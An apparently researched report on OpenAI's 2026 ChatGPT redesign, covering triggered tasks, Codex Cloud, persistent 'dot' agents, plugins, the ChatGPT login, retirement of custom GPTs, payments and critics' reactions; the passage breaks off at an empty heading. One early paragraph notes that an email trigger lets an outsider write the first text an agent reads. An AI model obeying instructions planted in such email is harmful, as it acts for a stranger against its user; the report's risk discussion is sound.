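**Triggered tasks** start when something happens in another service. The trigger can be a new Gmail message, a message in a Slack channel, or activity on a GitHub pull request. Users can limit Gmail triggers to a certain sender or subject. The other service notifies ChatGPT through a webhook, a message sent automatically when the event happens, so ChatGPT does not have to keep checking. To set up a task, the user describes the job in Work, then checks three fields that ChatGPT fills in: the trigger, any condition, and the instructions.

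A user's triggered tasks can together run up to 30 times an hour and 720 times a day. ChatGPT may group several events into one run. Plans also limit the number of active scheduled tasks. In November the limits were 3 on Free and Go, 5 on Plus, 10 on Business and Edu, and 15 on Pro and Enterprise. Free and Go users could not create triggered tasks, and Free users' ordinary tasks could run at most once a day, at an approximate time. The desktop app could show triggered tasks but not change their triggers.

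Unlike a schedule, an email trigger may let an outsider decide when the agent runs and write the text it reads first. Filtering by sender reduces this risk, and the task still pauses for actions that need approval. Users who have removed most of the approval prompts should be careful about what they allow an email-triggered task to do.

On 29 September, OpenAI let other plugins start tasks in a similar way, if their makers support it. The user still has to say what to watch for and what to do about it.

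**Codex Cloud** lets people select Codex on the web and on their phones, which they could not do under the July arrangement. A developer first sets up an environment with the project's code and the tools and other software it needs. Each task then gets its own isolated workspace on a computer that OpenAI manages. The developer can start a task at a desk, close the laptop and continue from a phone, but cannot set up the environment from the phone. Codex Remote still depends on the developer's own machine.

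Some older features, including a code-review service and the link to the project tracker Linear, continued to use OpenAI's previous cloud coding system in workspaces that already had it. OpenAI calls that system "Codex Cloud (Legacy)", so an administrator may have to manage two products with nearly the same name.

### Dots

OpenAI introduced dots on 29 September at DevDay, its developer conference. A dot is an agent that stays active between conversations. The user gives it a name, a goal, access to some apps, and rules about what it may do without asking. It appears in ChatGPT as a colourful, fuzzy character. Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that each dot runs on GPT-6 Astra, has its own cloud computer and browser, and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. Users can also reach the same dot through Slack or Microsoft Teams.

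Scheduled tasks can already do some of this. A monitoring task can even use what it found on earlier runs. But the user has to decide beforehand what it looks for and when it runs. A dot has a continuing responsibility, and can suggest or carry out next steps that nobody scheduled.

The salesperson's scheduled task would rank the deals at 7:30 every weekday and then do nothing until its next run. A dot assigned to keep those deals moving might detect a customer's reply that afternoon and offer a draft answer. Unlike the scheduled task, it would also need to judge which replies were worth interrupting the salesperson for.

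Since 28 October, a dot has been able to text its user updates through iMessage or RCS, the messaging standard on Android phones, and the user can text back. The dot has the same memory and plugins in texts as in the ChatGPT app. OpenAI says a dot can text only its owner, and neither the dot nor OpenAI can see the owner's other messages. An outside company, Linq, carries the texts. OpenAI says it has tested the texting system extensively for security weaknesses, using its own models and outside firms.

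Voorhees (2026), who attended DevDay and used a dot named Puck over the next few days, wrote the most detailed early review, *OpenAI's Dots*. Puck began with access only to its own virtual Linux computer and asked for more when his tasks required it. He thought OpenAI had paced the requests well. They felt natural, and he became comfortable letting Puck do more. That is good design, but it also means a user can end up granting a lot of access through small decisions that each seem reasonable.

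Voorhees had more trouble with his computers. He works on one Mac and keeps two others running scripts, but a dot can use only one Mac at a time, and he had to authorise each one on the Mac itself. When he was away from home, he had to connect to the other Mac remotely, give permission there, and switch back to his laptop. A poor Wi-Fi connection could make that impossible. He pointed out that Meta's rival agents, Muses, can join a user's private network through a service called Tailscale, which would solve the problem.

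OpenAI also allowed Voorhees only one dot, so all his projects shared one long conversation, which he could not search. OpenAI said Astra is a good enough generalist to make specialised agents unnecessary, but Voorhees wanted several dots to keep his projects apart. He thought OpenAI was worried about server capacity, especially as dots did not yet count against subscribers' usage. The company told him it planned to allow more than one.

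In the meantime, he moved larger projects into separate Codex threads and had Puck manage them, which he found reliable the couple of times he tried it. Moving written work into Space, OpenAI's new area for shared documents, also helped, though he found it a bit buggy. His review is useful for understanding what using a dot is like, but a few days of one enthusiast's work cannot show how often a dot makes mistakes.

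Dots reached the UK and the EU on 2 December, for both Plus and Pro subscribers. Graham Barlow tried one for TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new Dots feature launches in the UK and EU today*, connecting it to his Google email and calendar. He was impressed that it had already spotted something he had missed, and he most liked what it did without being asked. A few good surprises are encouraging, but keeping useless messages to a minimum is harder for a proactive assistant.

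## Partner apps, shared documents and everyday services

By December 2026 ChatGPT had some version of WeChat's mini-apps, login and payments. Plugins, available on every plan, connected it to outside services. ChatGPT's login was available worldwide, but only at companies that had adopted it. Payments came last, in mid-November, and were at first available only to Americans on the Pro plans.

### What became of Canva and Booking.com

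The Financial Times had named Canva and Booking.com as partners that the redesign would promote, but neither was new to ChatGPT. *OpenAI launches apps inside ChatGPT, with new Apps SDK*, a report on OpenAI's October 2025 developer conference, lists both among the first outside apps, along with Coursera, Expedia, Figma, Spotify and Zillow. Users could tag Canva in a conversation to have it design a poster. VentureBeat reported at the time that people could log in to their accounts with these companies from ChatGPT, and that developers would later be able to charge for their apps.

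People who had already connected Canva or Booking.com probably noticed little change when the Plugin Directory arrived in July. OpenAI announced nothing new for either company in its release notes from June to the end of October.

OpenAI did start steering people towards connected software more generally. On 14 August, some paying users began to see home page suggestions based on their past conversations and connected tools. A week later, OpenAI changed its plugin rankings on the web and mobile to favour plugins that people keep using after installing them. That is close to what the newspaper predicted, but this ranking probably suits Canva better than Booking.com, because a designer may open Canva every day while most people book a hotel a few times a year.

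### Plugins and the ChatGPT login

On 29 September OpenAI began letting plugins add interactive panels, sidebar views, and viewers or editors for certain file types. A user can fill in a partner's form beside the conversation, or select something in the panel for ChatGPT to work on. This is the closest ChatGPT has come to WeChat's mini-apps, because the partner can design part of the screen as well as supply data.

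OpenAI launched the Sign in with ChatGPT login in beta on 29 July with Airtable, GitLab, HubSpot, Notion, Supabase and Vercel. All six sell mainly to software developers or office teams. The login is available worldwide, including to employees of Enterprise customers that allow it.

According to Supabase, which hosts databases, the user adds its plugin in ChatGPT, signs in with one click, checks a consent screen listing what the plugin can access, and returns to the conversation. The user can cancel the connection later from Supabase's dashboard. Vercel, a web-hosting company, also put the "Sign in with ChatGPT" button on its ordinary login page. *Sign in with ChatGPT is now available on Vercel* (Roberts, Bórquez and Dodds, 2026) says that a team's existing security requirements, such as two-factor authentication, still apply.

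The partner receives the user's name, email address and profile picture, but not their conversations or ChatGPT's memory of them. This is less private in one respect than WeChat's login, which gives each mini-app a different identifier for the same user. People usually use the same email address everywhere, so two partners could compare their customer lists and find the people they share. The email address also helps a partner match a new login to an existing account.

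*Sign in with ChatGPT* (2026), an analysis for Codex developers, grouped OpenAI with Google, Apple and Microsoft as an identity provider. It argued that OpenAI's login differs from theirs because it is tied to an AI system that can carry out tasks in the service. This is true when someone connects a plugin, but the user has to approve the agent's access separately. Using the button on Vercel's login page does not by itself let an agent do anything there.

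Companies may not want employees to make these decisions alone. In its Enterprise release notes, OpenAI (2026) described a page where administrators can set rules for the login and for connected apps, see which employees use them, and cut off an app's access.

### ChatGPT inside other companies' apps

Also on 29 September, OpenAI began a limited preview that lets Plus and Pro users use their ChatGPT allowance in other companies' apps. Normally the app's developer pays OpenAI for the model or asks each user for an API key, a code that lets the app charge its usage to the user's own developer account. In the preview, users choose which apps may use their allowance and set a limit for each. Apps can use credits the user has bought only if the user also agrees to that.

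For a small developer, this could remove one of the main costs of running an AI product, though the user's allowance will run out sooner. It also reverses the usual super app arrangement, because the customer is in someone else's app while ChatGPT supplies the model.

People can also use ChatGPT inside messaging apps. On 13 July it returned to WhatsApp in the European Economic Area, where people can message it without a ChatGPT account. It is available on Kakao in South Korea and on Viber in some countries.

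### The retirement of custom GPTs

On 11 September OpenAI announced plans to retire custom GPTs and move their makers to plugins. A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT that someone has set up for a particular purpose, with its own instructions, reference files and tools. A company might have one that answers questions about its travel policy.

OpenAI had made the opposite move in 2023, when it moved from its first plugins to GPTs. Gizmodo quoted developers who objected, including one who thought plugins were "superior to Custom GPTs". The new plugins can hold instructions and reference files, so they cover more of what a GPT does than the old ones did. They also remove a restriction on GPTs, which, according to OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT*, can use either ready-made apps or "actions" (connections to outside systems that the GPT's maker defines), but not both.

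People with personal accounts had lost the ability to create GPTs before the announcement. On 18 August, *Custom GPT does not reuse an Action response* (2026), a bug report, quoted an OpenAI help article saying so. The bug was that, after the GPT-5.6 rollout, a GPT failed to reuse data from an action when the user sent the next message.

Enterprise customers had longer. OpenAI first planned to stop them from creating GPTs on 25 September, according to a timetable on the blog of Pickaxe, which sells a platform for AI assistants. OpenAI later moved that date to 26 October. The retirement date of 11 December was unchanged when Blanco (2026), in *Retiro de GPT personalizados*, reviewed the plan on 2 December. Enterprise customers with an approved extension originally had until 11 February 2027. Januschewsky (2026), who checked OpenAI's guidance on 7 December, gives 28 February in *Custom GPTs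 werden abgeschaltet*, so OpenAI seems to have added a couple of weeks.

The Austrian blogger Januschewsky also reports that the instructions, reference files and connected apps transfer from the last published version of the GPT, but custom actions, the choice of model and the sharing settings do not. Januschewsky thinks the move itself is quick and most of the work is in replacing what doesn't transfer. That seems right for the travel-policy assistant, which needs little more than its instructions and files. Moving a GPT that uses an action to check stock in a company's own database is a much bigger job, since someone has to rebuild the connection.

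Access may be the worse problem, and developers raised it within weeks of the announcement. Every migrated plugin starts as private, so its maker has to share it again. OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ* warns that people who can use a public GPT may not be able to use the plugin that replaces it. A GPT made in an Enterprise workspace follows that workspace's timetable, even for outsiders who use it from a personal account. Blanco wrote that the old links will lead to a page nobody can open once the GPTs are retired. Someone who relies on a stranger's GPT therefore depends on that person to migrate it and share the new plugin.

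Pickaxe, which would like some GPT makers as customers, pointed out that an internal assistant and a paid coaching product may have similar instructions but need very different access and billing. The point is sound, because OpenAI's migration tool moves the contents of a GPT, but a coach who sells access to one also has to move the clients.

### Files and documents

OpenAI began with files people already kept elsewhere. From 13 August, users could browse Google Drive in Library, where ChatGPT stores files. They could open a document beside the conversation or have ChatGPT work across a whole folder. The files stay in Drive, and ChatGPT can edit the originals if the user permits it and the software supports it. At first, the feature did not include drives shared by a whole team.

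Box, Dropbox and SharePoint followed on 10 September. Both releases started on the web for Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Edu, with mobile to come later. OpenAI's announcement included Go subscribers in one sentence and left them out of the next, so it is unclear whether they got the September additions.

On 9 September OpenAI also let people share files and folders from Library, giving others viewer or editor access. A file uploaded to someone else's folder belongs to the folder's owner. If the owner removes the uploader, the file stays and the uploader loses access to it, so anyone contributing to a client's folder should keep a copy.

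On 29 September, Space replaced Library for some accounts. It holds Pages, documents that several people can write and comment on together, each with their own ChatGPT. Sharing a Page does not expose anyone's private chats or memory, but everyone who can view the Page can see whatever ChatGPT has put on it from those chats. A Mac plugin, in beta for Pro and Business, can take notes in meetings and save them to Space. OpenAI says it deletes the audio once the notes are ready.

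Slides arrived on 16 October. A team can edit a presentation together, ask ChatGPT to change it, and present it without leaving ChatGPT. On the web, they can export it to PowerPoint, PDF or Google Slides. This part of the super app depends least on partners, because a group can write, discuss and present its work in ChatGPT.

But few people have Space or Slides, because OpenAI limited them to the Pro, Business and Enterprise plans, on the web and in the desktop app. Plus subscribers could use Work, but they did not get OpenAI's own place to edit the results with colleagues.

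The Microsoft add-ins reached far more people. ChatGPT for PowerPoint became generally available worldwide on 6 July, and Word joined PowerPoint and Excel in the same add-in on 17 September, both on every plan. ChatGPT appears in a sidebar and can draft, revise or reformat the open document, which stays in Microsoft's program. A Free user can have ChatGPT rewrite a report in Word but not in a ChatGPT Page. On plans where Codex and other premium features share an allowance, using ChatGPT in Word also counts against it.

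### Health, money, restaurants and clothes

OpenAI's everyday services mostly help people understand or choose something, and leave the last step to the user or another company. The table includes ChatGPT Wallet, the payment system OpenAI announced in November.

| Service | Who got it, and when (2026) | Who completes the transaction |
|---|---|---|
| Finances | US only: Pro on 15 May, Plus on 26 June, Free and Go on 2 October | The user, elsewhere; ChatGPT cannot move money |
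| Health | US adults on Free, Go, Plus and Pro, from 23 July | There is none; ChatGPT explains the data |
| Restaurant reservations | All plans, from 10 August; OpenTable worldwide, Yelp in the US and Canada, Resy in the US | The user picks a time in ChatGPT, and the partner provides the reservation |
| Clothing try-on | Mobile and web, from 1 October | The user and the shop; the feature only makes a picture |
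| ChatGPT Wallet | US Pro subscribers, through dots, announced 13 November | The dot, once the user has passed a security check |

Finances connects to bank and investment accounts through Plaid, a company that links such accounts to apps. It shows spending, upcoming bills, subscriptions and investments, and answers questions about them. From 21 September, Plus and Pro users could also add an Experian credit report. Finances can point out a forgotten streaming subscription, but it cannot pay bills, place trades or file taxes.

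Health combines medical records with Apple Health data such as sleep and activity. People can ask what a test result means or prepare questions for a doctor, though OpenAI says the feature is not for diagnosis. The company also says it does not use connected records, or conversations that draw on them, to train its foundation models or target ads. The promise about ads matters because OpenAI shows ads to Free and Go users in some countries.

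Neither promise covers when ChatGPT may use the data in a conversation. Since OpenAI loosened the default in September, someone who connects their records to ask about one blood test may find that ChatGPT later uses them to help plan a holiday. Some people will find this helpful, but others will want to change the setting.

Restaurant booking comes closest to an ordinary WeChat mini-app. The user gives a place, time and party size, sees the available tables in the answer, and selects one to book. OpenAI's announcement does not make clear whether the final confirmation happens in ChatGPT or on the partner's site. The feature works in chat but not in Work, though Plus and Pro users can still send Work's browser to a restaurant's website.

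Product listings for clothes and accessories have a "Try on" button. The user takes or uploads a selfie, and ChatGPT generates a picture of them wearing the item. People can also upload a picture of clothing found elsewhere, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Adds Virtual Try-On Feature to ChatGPT* (2026). ChatGPT keeps the selfie for future use unless the user deletes it. The generated picture may help someone choose a colour, but it doesn't show whether the item will fit.

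### Payment inside ChatGPT

Before the redesign, OpenAI had tried to complete sales in chat with a feature called Instant Checkout. Walmart offered about 200,000 products through it from November 2025, then ended the trial. Albu (2026) reported in *Walmart drops OpenAI checkout and deploys Sparky on AI platforms* that shoppers were about a third as likely to buy in ChatGPT as when they clicked through to Walmart's site. The two groups may have differed, since people who click through are probably keener to buy. Still, the gap was large enough that Walmart put its own shopping assistant, Sparky, into ChatGPT instead, and customers now pay in Walmart's system.

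On 10 June, three days after the Financial Times report, Visa announced that it was building its payment network into ChatGPT (ABC News, *Visa plugs its payment network into ChatGPT*, 2026). ChatGPT Wallet followed five months later. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) also names American Express and Mastercard as partners.

The wallet gives the agent a payment token in place of the card number, so the agent can pay without seeing the card details. The user has to pass a security check for every purchase, which *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) described as a Face ID check. Buyers keep their card's rewards and its protections for eligible disputes.

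Unlike Instant Checkout, the dot shops on the seller's website, and the seller can take payment through its existing systems. This should avoid some of the work of building a separate shop inside ChatGPT. But many websites try to block automated visitors, and fraud systems may treat an agent's purchase as suspicious. OpenAI says sellers and payment companies will need to deal with both problems, and it released tools and guidance to help them. It says it started with Pro subscribers, a small part of the 1.2 billion people it says use ChatGPT each week, partly because it needs to learn about these problems.

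The check on every purchase also prevents a dot from buying anything without its owner. A dot could detect at 3 a.m. that concert tickets have gone on sale, but it cannot buy them until its owner wakes up. That limit is probably sensible for a new payment system.

In September, before dots or the wallet came out, PYMNTS's *Meta’s Muse Tops ChatGPT as AI Agents Head for Checkout* (2026) predicted that it would be hard to persuade shoppers to give an agent their passwords, inbox and payment method. In ChatGPT, the model now does not see passwords, and the wallet hides the card number. The inbox is harder to protect this way, because a dot has to read someone's email to manage it.

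## The case for building ChatGPT around agents

OpenAI built all of this on the belief that people want ChatGPT to do things for them. In interviews since March, its executives have argued roughly that people gain more from finished work than from answers, and that Codex was already finishing work for people who don't program. In their view, OpenAI could improve that agent faster if it stopped building several overlapping products, and ChatGPT was the obvious place to put the agent because hundreds of millions of people already used ChatGPT every week.

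### Finished work instead of answers

In September, Greg Brockman said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that people who use chat in place of a search engine don't clearly benefit when the models become more intelligent. A better model can't give a much better answer about the boiling point of water, but it can take on a longer job and make fewer mistakes.

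In its July announcement, OpenAI said its finance team had used Work to cut the month-end close from days to hours. Its sales team had turned a first conversation with a customer into a tailored prototype within 24 hours, which normally takes weeks. Zapier, which sells automation software, used Work to review thousands of sales leads a month and found potential sales worth seven figures. These examples come from OpenAI and a customer it chose to feature, and Zapier's figure doesn't count completed sales. But chat alone couldn't save that much time, because the finance team would still have to find the figures, reconcile them and make the slides.

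Most people never close a company's books, though. In an interview for Stratechery, Ben Thompson asked Brockman how many customers actually want to be productive. Brockman replied that thinking only about productivity was too narrow, since people would also want the agent to book tickets or a haircut. He had given a smaller example in April in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, a podcast interview published by Kantrowitz. He could never remember how to set the hot corners on his laptop, which trigger a shortcut when the pointer reaches a corner of the screen, so he would ask Codex to do it.

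Sam Altman's own habits don't fit this premise well. In August he told the podcaster David Senra that he still clicks through his email, copies and pastes, and keeps a to-do list, much as he has for twenty years, even though he has Codex. He joked that this made no sense unless he secretly liked it, according to a Chinese transcript, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI创始人最新万字访谈实录* (2026). Altman also admitted that when GPT-4 came out in 2023, he had expected AI to upend the software industry much sooner, and that he had underestimated how long people and companies stick to their habits.

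Altman's explanation, according to the interview summary in 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026), was that AI has not yet had its "iPhone moment", a product that changes how people use the technology. He added that agents still know too little about their users' work. He may well be right, which would also mean that people could gain a lot from finished work and still not change how they use ChatGPT for years.

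### What Codex users were already doing

Codex had 1.6 million weekly users in early March, according to Fortune (2026). By 9 July OpenAI counted more than 5 million, and said that over 1 million people used it for work outside software development. Unlike the June figure of about 20%, the 1 million figure describes what people used Codex for. But 20% of 5 million is 1 million, so OpenAI may have reworded the same figure.

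The growth is more impressive because Codex was hard for these people to use. Brockman told Kantrowitz that its usability was "quite low" for anyone but software engineers, because other users ran into setup errors that only a developer would know how to fix. Even so, people who had never programmed were using it to build websites. Someone on OpenAI's communications team had connected it to Slack and email to sort through feedback. Kantrowitz had heard of another user whose Codex built a plugin for the video-editing program Adobe Premiere and started editing a video. Brockman thought OpenAI had already done the hard part by building a capable agent, and that removing the obstacles would be easier.

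Sottiaux made a bolder prediction, telling Heath (2026) in *Inside OpenAI's super app plan* that within six months AI would change all knowledge work the way it had changed programming. Altman's comments in August suggest this was too optimistic.

People who put up with a developer's tool to get their work done are unusually motivated, so their success is weak evidence of how everyone else would do. A million people was also only about one in 900 of ChatGPT's weekly users. OpenAI had already offered agents to ordinary ChatGPT users, and few had adopted them.

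Sottiaux's answer to that history was to introduce people to agents gradually, as well as to improve the models. In a WIRED interview, *Meet the OpenAI Engineer Leading ChatGPT’s Biggest Transformation Yet*, he said that ChatGPT would first do something small for people and take on bigger tasks as their confidence grew. They would then teach friends and family, and the model would act "almost as a mentor". This is a sensible plan for people who don't know what an agent is for. But the first version of the July desktop app didn't start small. It opened in Work and moved chat to the sidebar.

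### One agent to build instead of several

Fidji Simo complained of "too many apps and stacks" in an internal memo in March, but she also defended the consolidation publicly. According to TechSpot, she wrote that companies go through phases of exploration and refocus, and that they should double down on a bet when it starts to work, as Codex had.

An episode from late 2025 supports her. Many people found that they couldn't copy text from the ChatGPT Mac app with the usual keyboard shortcut. Stephan Casas, one of the app's developers, explained that nearly everyone who worked on it had been busy building the Atlas browser, according to a post in the software developer Allen Pike's series *Large Language Models* (2026). OpenAI discontinued Atlas the following summer.

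Altman accepted some of the blame. In early 2025 OpenAI worried that its revenue would not keep up with the computing power it was buying, so it started consumer and media businesses that could use the spare chips. He now finds this absurd, according to 龙玥's *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, a Chinese account of his July appearance on the podcast Invest Like the Best.

By 2026 OpenAI had the opposite problem. Brockman told Kantrowitz that it lacked the computing power even for its two priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that can solve hard problems. Sora's video models also came from a separate line of research, while OpenAI kept ChatGPT's image generator partly because it uses the same architecture as the GPT models. Altman believed Sora would have been a very successful business but closed it to free computing power for coding, according to *Sam Altman Admits OpenAI Undershot Compute* (Podcast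 Alpha, 2026).

Brockman saw the combined app as the visible part of a larger and more important change underneath. An agent needs a harness, the software that gives the model its context, connects it to tools, and runs the loop in which it acts and reads the results. OpenAI had several slightly different harnesses and wanted a single one. With a shared harness, an improvement to how an agent uses a browser, for example, can also help with coding and office work.

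This is a good argument for sharing a harness, but OpenAI could have put the same harness in two separate apps. The shortage of computing power is also a better reason to close Sora than to offer a billion people an agent that can run for hours. Thompson asked Brockman whether OpenAI was "shipping the internal org chart", a product that made sense inside the company but left customers to work out what it could do. Brockman answered that chat, agents, personal use and office work would eventually merge. He said OpenAI had to help people through the change, and that the AI could suggest connecting another app when it would be useful. Such suggestions might help people learn to use the new app, but his answer gives no reason why they needed to leave the old one.

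Pike, who is outside OpenAI, supported the company's related decision to use Electron for the new Mac app. Electron lets developers write an app once with web technology and run it on Mac, Windows and Linux. The previous Mac app was native, meaning that OpenAI's developers wrote it specifically for Apple's system. Electron apps are usually larger than native ones and often slower, so the change annoyed many Mac users.

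*The Persistent Gravity of Cross Platform* (Pike, 2021) explains why rich companies build cross-platform apps when they could afford a native app for each system. Teams of three to six people at Pike's own firm had little trouble keeping native apps consistent. But at a large company, a salesperson might promise a feature that exists only on the platform they checked, or a help page might be wrong for Android. The password manager 1Password even rated password strength differently across platforms. Managers respond to these inconsistencies by adding meetings and procedures, and the product stops improving.

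Coding agents ought to weaken this argument, since they can write several versions of the same app. Breunig (2026), in *Why is Claude an Electron App?*, made that point in February about Anthropic's desktop app, which also uses Electron. Pike replied to this kind of objection the day after the ChatGPT launch. He wrote that agents help teams add features faster, so the bottleneck is increasingly the people who check each version's quality, and four versions are harder to check than one. He called the first release "clumsy" but still thought shared code was the "least-bad way" to coordinate a massive team on a fast-changing product.

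I find no flaw in Pike's advice, but it only supports using the same code on Mac and Windows. OpenAI could have followed it with separate Electron apps for ChatGPT and Codex.

### Reaching the people already in ChatGPT

Alexander Embiricos, then Codex's product lead, told Heath in April that OpenAI wanted to bring Codex to ChatGPT's 900 million users without making them learn anything new. Brockman described ChatGPT's users as an investment that would become more valuable as the models improved. He estimated that perhaps a third of the US population used ChatGPT every week.

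Vaughan, an outsider, put it more bluntly. *The Super App Gambit* (Vaughan, 2026) calls the July merger a "distribution play", not a product improvement, and says Codex gained access to hundreds of millions of users overnight. That overstates Codex's reach, because most of those users still had to install the desktop app to see either agent.

Andrew Ambrosino, who leads the ChatGPT and Codex app, called the July release "the start of the superapp" in a conversation with Kantrowitz that week, reported in Big Technology's *OpenAI's Plans For Its New ChatGPT Superapp*. He said that agents for office work often can't do things that coding agents can, and that OpenAI was trying to avoid this. The choice between Work and Codex therefore changed the experience around the agent but not what it could do. When Kantrowitz asked why the app didn't make that choice automatically, Ambrosino replied that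 in many cases OpenAI couldn't tell which one a person needed.

Existing users also bring years of conversations. If someone has asked ChatGPT about local barbers, the agent could use that to book an appointment they would like. A rival starting from nothing can't do this. But after some internal debate, OpenAI decided the agent would not rely heavily on memories of those conversations unless the user asked it to. The decision is easy to defend on privacy grounds, but it gives up part of the benefit of combining chat and the agent in one product.

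### The News Feed comparison

M.G. Siegler intensely disliked the new Mac app, but the subtitle of his article, *The ChatGPT "Super App" Sort of Super Sucks*, allows that the change may be "ultimately the right call". He compared it with Facebook's introduction of the News Feed, the page that gathers updates from a person's friends. Users hated that change too, but it became one of the best decisions the company ever made.

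A week later Siegler found a less flattering precedent in Netflix's 2011 attempt to move its DVD-by-mail business into a separate service called Qwikster. Netflix lost customers and had to reverse course. In *OpenAI Makes ChatGPT ChatGPT Again*, he argued that Netflix was right about streaming but too early, and that OpenAI could be right about agents but too early as well.

John Gruber, who writes the blog Daring Fireball, had already given the best reason to doubt the Facebook comparison. He wrote in March, and repeated on launch day in his blog's *Linked List* (2026), that people stay on Facebook even when it gets worse because their friends are there. ChatGPT has no such network effect, so an unhappy user can move to Claude or Gemini without persuading anyone else to switch. The News Feed also gave people more of what they already came to Facebook for, while Work asks them to start using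 ChatGPT for something else. The comparison shows that early anger can be a poor guide to whether a redesign will succeed, but it gives OpenAI much less reason to expect that its users will wait.

### Anthropic, business customers and the stock market

OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hurry. Ramp, a corporate-card company that tracks business spending, put adoption among US businesses in May at 34.4% for Anthropic and 32.3% for OpenAI. Anthropic was ahead for the first time, which Nolan attributed largely to its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic had followed Claude Code with Claude Cowork. Reuters' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, adding to competition for professional AI tools* (2026) presented Work as part of the same competition.

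The redesigned ChatGPT closely resembles Claude's desktop app, which already contained chat, Cowork and Claude Code when OpenAI put Chat, Work and Codex in one program. Ambrosino more or less accepted the comparison, telling Kantrowitz that "going first has its weaknesses" and that OpenAI had now seen how such a product should work. Brockman said in April that OpenAI had been behind on usability. He said it had trained models that excelled at programming competitions but had paid too little attention to the messy code at real companies. He thought it had since caught up.

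Catching up may not help OpenAI for long. The technology analyst Benedict Evans pointed out that Work did much the same thing as Cowork, and that the leading labs overtake one another every month or two without any gaining a lasting lead (Evans (2026), in *12 July 2026*). OpenAI's advantage would then have to come from its users, so annoying them would do the company more harm.

An all-in-one app is harder to sell to large companies, which Nolan noted tend to distrust products that promise to do everything and prefer tools that fit their existing systems. Sottiaux answered that the technology is much the same at home and at work, because in both cases the agent needs the right context and tools and must avoid undue risks. That is plausible for the agent itself, but a bank buying software also cares about audit records and who is responsible for mistakes.

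OpenAI's executives also seem to disagree about how much to leave to other companies. Altman told Senra that OpenAI should be a platform, with one way in for users and an API, or programming interface, that other businesses can build on. Brockman told Kantrowitz that people could build a plugin for finance or law but generally wouldn't have to, because the super app would be so broad. Brockman's plan would probably leave less room for a start-up that sells legal software.

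The planned stock market listing may have been another reason for the redesign. The Next Web argued in May that investors would find one platform easier to understand than a collection of apps, and Nolan wrote that the super app was partly meant to convince them that OpenAI was more than a chatbot company. Both are journalists' interpretations, but they fit the Financial Times' description of ChatGPT as a route to more profitable products. The Next Web expected the listing in the last quarter of 2026, but by mid-August Fortune (2026) expected it in 2027, which would give the redesign more time to show results before investors judged it.

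Siegler thought OpenAI valued people who only chat less than people who use agents, because chat-only users bring in less money now. He added that chat-only users, the larger group, could become more valuable if advertising in ChatGPT succeeds. But ChatGPT's share of visits to AI services fell from 86.7% to 64.5% in a year, while Google's Gemini rose from 5.7% to 21.5%, according to SimilarWeb traffic figures cited by The Next Web. An agent modelled on Claude Cowork may help OpenAI win back businesses from Anthropic, but it is less clear that it would stop people from switching to another chatbot.

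## The case against the redesign

The critics wrote mostly about the new desktop app, especially the Mac version. Few objected to agents themselves. Siegler, whose 10 July account was the most detailed, understood why OpenAI wanted the change but thought the company had made a mess of a straightforward app.

### What a Mac user saw on 9 and 10 July

When Siegler updated his existing ChatGPT app, he got a newer version of the same app. The redesigned app was separate and opened in "ChatGPT Work", which he took for an edition for companies. He clicked on the name to get back to ordinary ChatGPT, but the menu's only other option was "ChatGPT Codex". He found Chat in the sidebar, below the items for new tasks, scheduled tasks and plugins. When he clicked on it, a chat box popped up from the bottom of the window. He could drag the box around or open it in its own window, but its minimize button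 closed it.

Reports differ on whether the box included earlier chats. 9to5Mac reported that it gave no access to earlier conversations or projects. A long-time Mac user wrote on OpenAI's forum, in *Desktop app redesign removed chat history from the sidebar*, that the old chats were there but loaded slowly, a few at a time, and that projects were missing.

The main text box now read "Do anything" instead of "Ask ChatGPT". Siegler found that it also answered ordinary questions, so people could chat without finding the pop-up. But they would be using Work, which counted against their usage allowance. Ordinary chats did not, according to 爱范儿's *Codex大改版口碑塌房，GPT-5.6成了Token刺客* (2026), a Chinese round-up of the reactions. Someone could therefore use up an allowance meant for long tasks by chatting in the main text box.

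Much of the rest still looked like Codex. In *macOS app does not show chat history or Projects*, a puzzled user listed View menu commands such as "Open Terminal" and "Toggle File Tree". The remains of the Atlas browser were in a side panel, which Siegler had to open with a button in the top right corner. He liked the new model slider, which ran from "Faster" to "Smarter", but thought six settings were too many.

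The website opened in Chat and had a switch at the top for Work, which Siegler found much clearer. He guessed that OpenAI expected people who downloaded the Mac app to want an agent, and everyone else to use the web. That wasn't true of him, because he had kept the old Mac app running all day for quick questions, which he could ask from any program with a keyboard shortcut.

### Names and defaults

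Siegler thought a product called ChatGPT should obviously open in chat. Claude's desktop app, which OpenAI seems to have imitated, opens that way. Adam Engst reached the same conclusion from the user numbers in TidBITS's *OpenAI Shuffles ChatGPT Apps, Kills Atlas Browser, Improves Voice*. He reasoned that everyone who used ChatGPT used chat, while about 5 million people used Codex and nobody yet used Work, which had just come out.

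Opening in Work made the new agent hard to miss, but the name did little to explain what it was for. Siegler assumed OpenAI wanted to echo Claude Cowork, but he thought far more people would think of Microsoft's office software, or simply of the office, and conclude that Work was not for personal use. Brockman wanted the same agent to book tickets and haircuts, and few people would look under "Work" for help with personal tasks like these.

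In a Threads review quoted in Daring Fireball's *Can Someone Explain to Me How to Get ‘ChatGPT Classic’?* (2026), Benedict Evans asked, "What is the difference between a project, a task and a chat?" He also asked why choosing plugins led him to templates, and whether he could ever finish the setup if he didn't use Slack or Google Drive. Evans analyses technology companies for a living, so a casual user was unlikely to find the answers more easily.

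Other experts could not see how Work differed from Codex. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, understood Claude Cowork as a deliberately safer and slightly weaker alternative to Claude Code for people who don't program. But he couldn't see what he would gain or lose by using Work instead of Codex, according to 爱范儿. Simon Willison asked whether Codex could do everything Work could, and whether a software engineer would ever have a reason to switch. People at OpenAI replied that the two had the same features and history and differed only in their interface.

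That reply clears up the confusion but makes the names look worse, because "Work" and "Codex" sound like two kinds of job when users were really choosing how much code they wanted to see. Some Codex users also concluded from the launch that OpenAI would eventually shut their tool down. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits it "didn't get everything quite right" with ChatGPT Work launch* reported that Sottiaux blamed this on announcements that had focused too much on Work.

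### A web app in place of a Mac app

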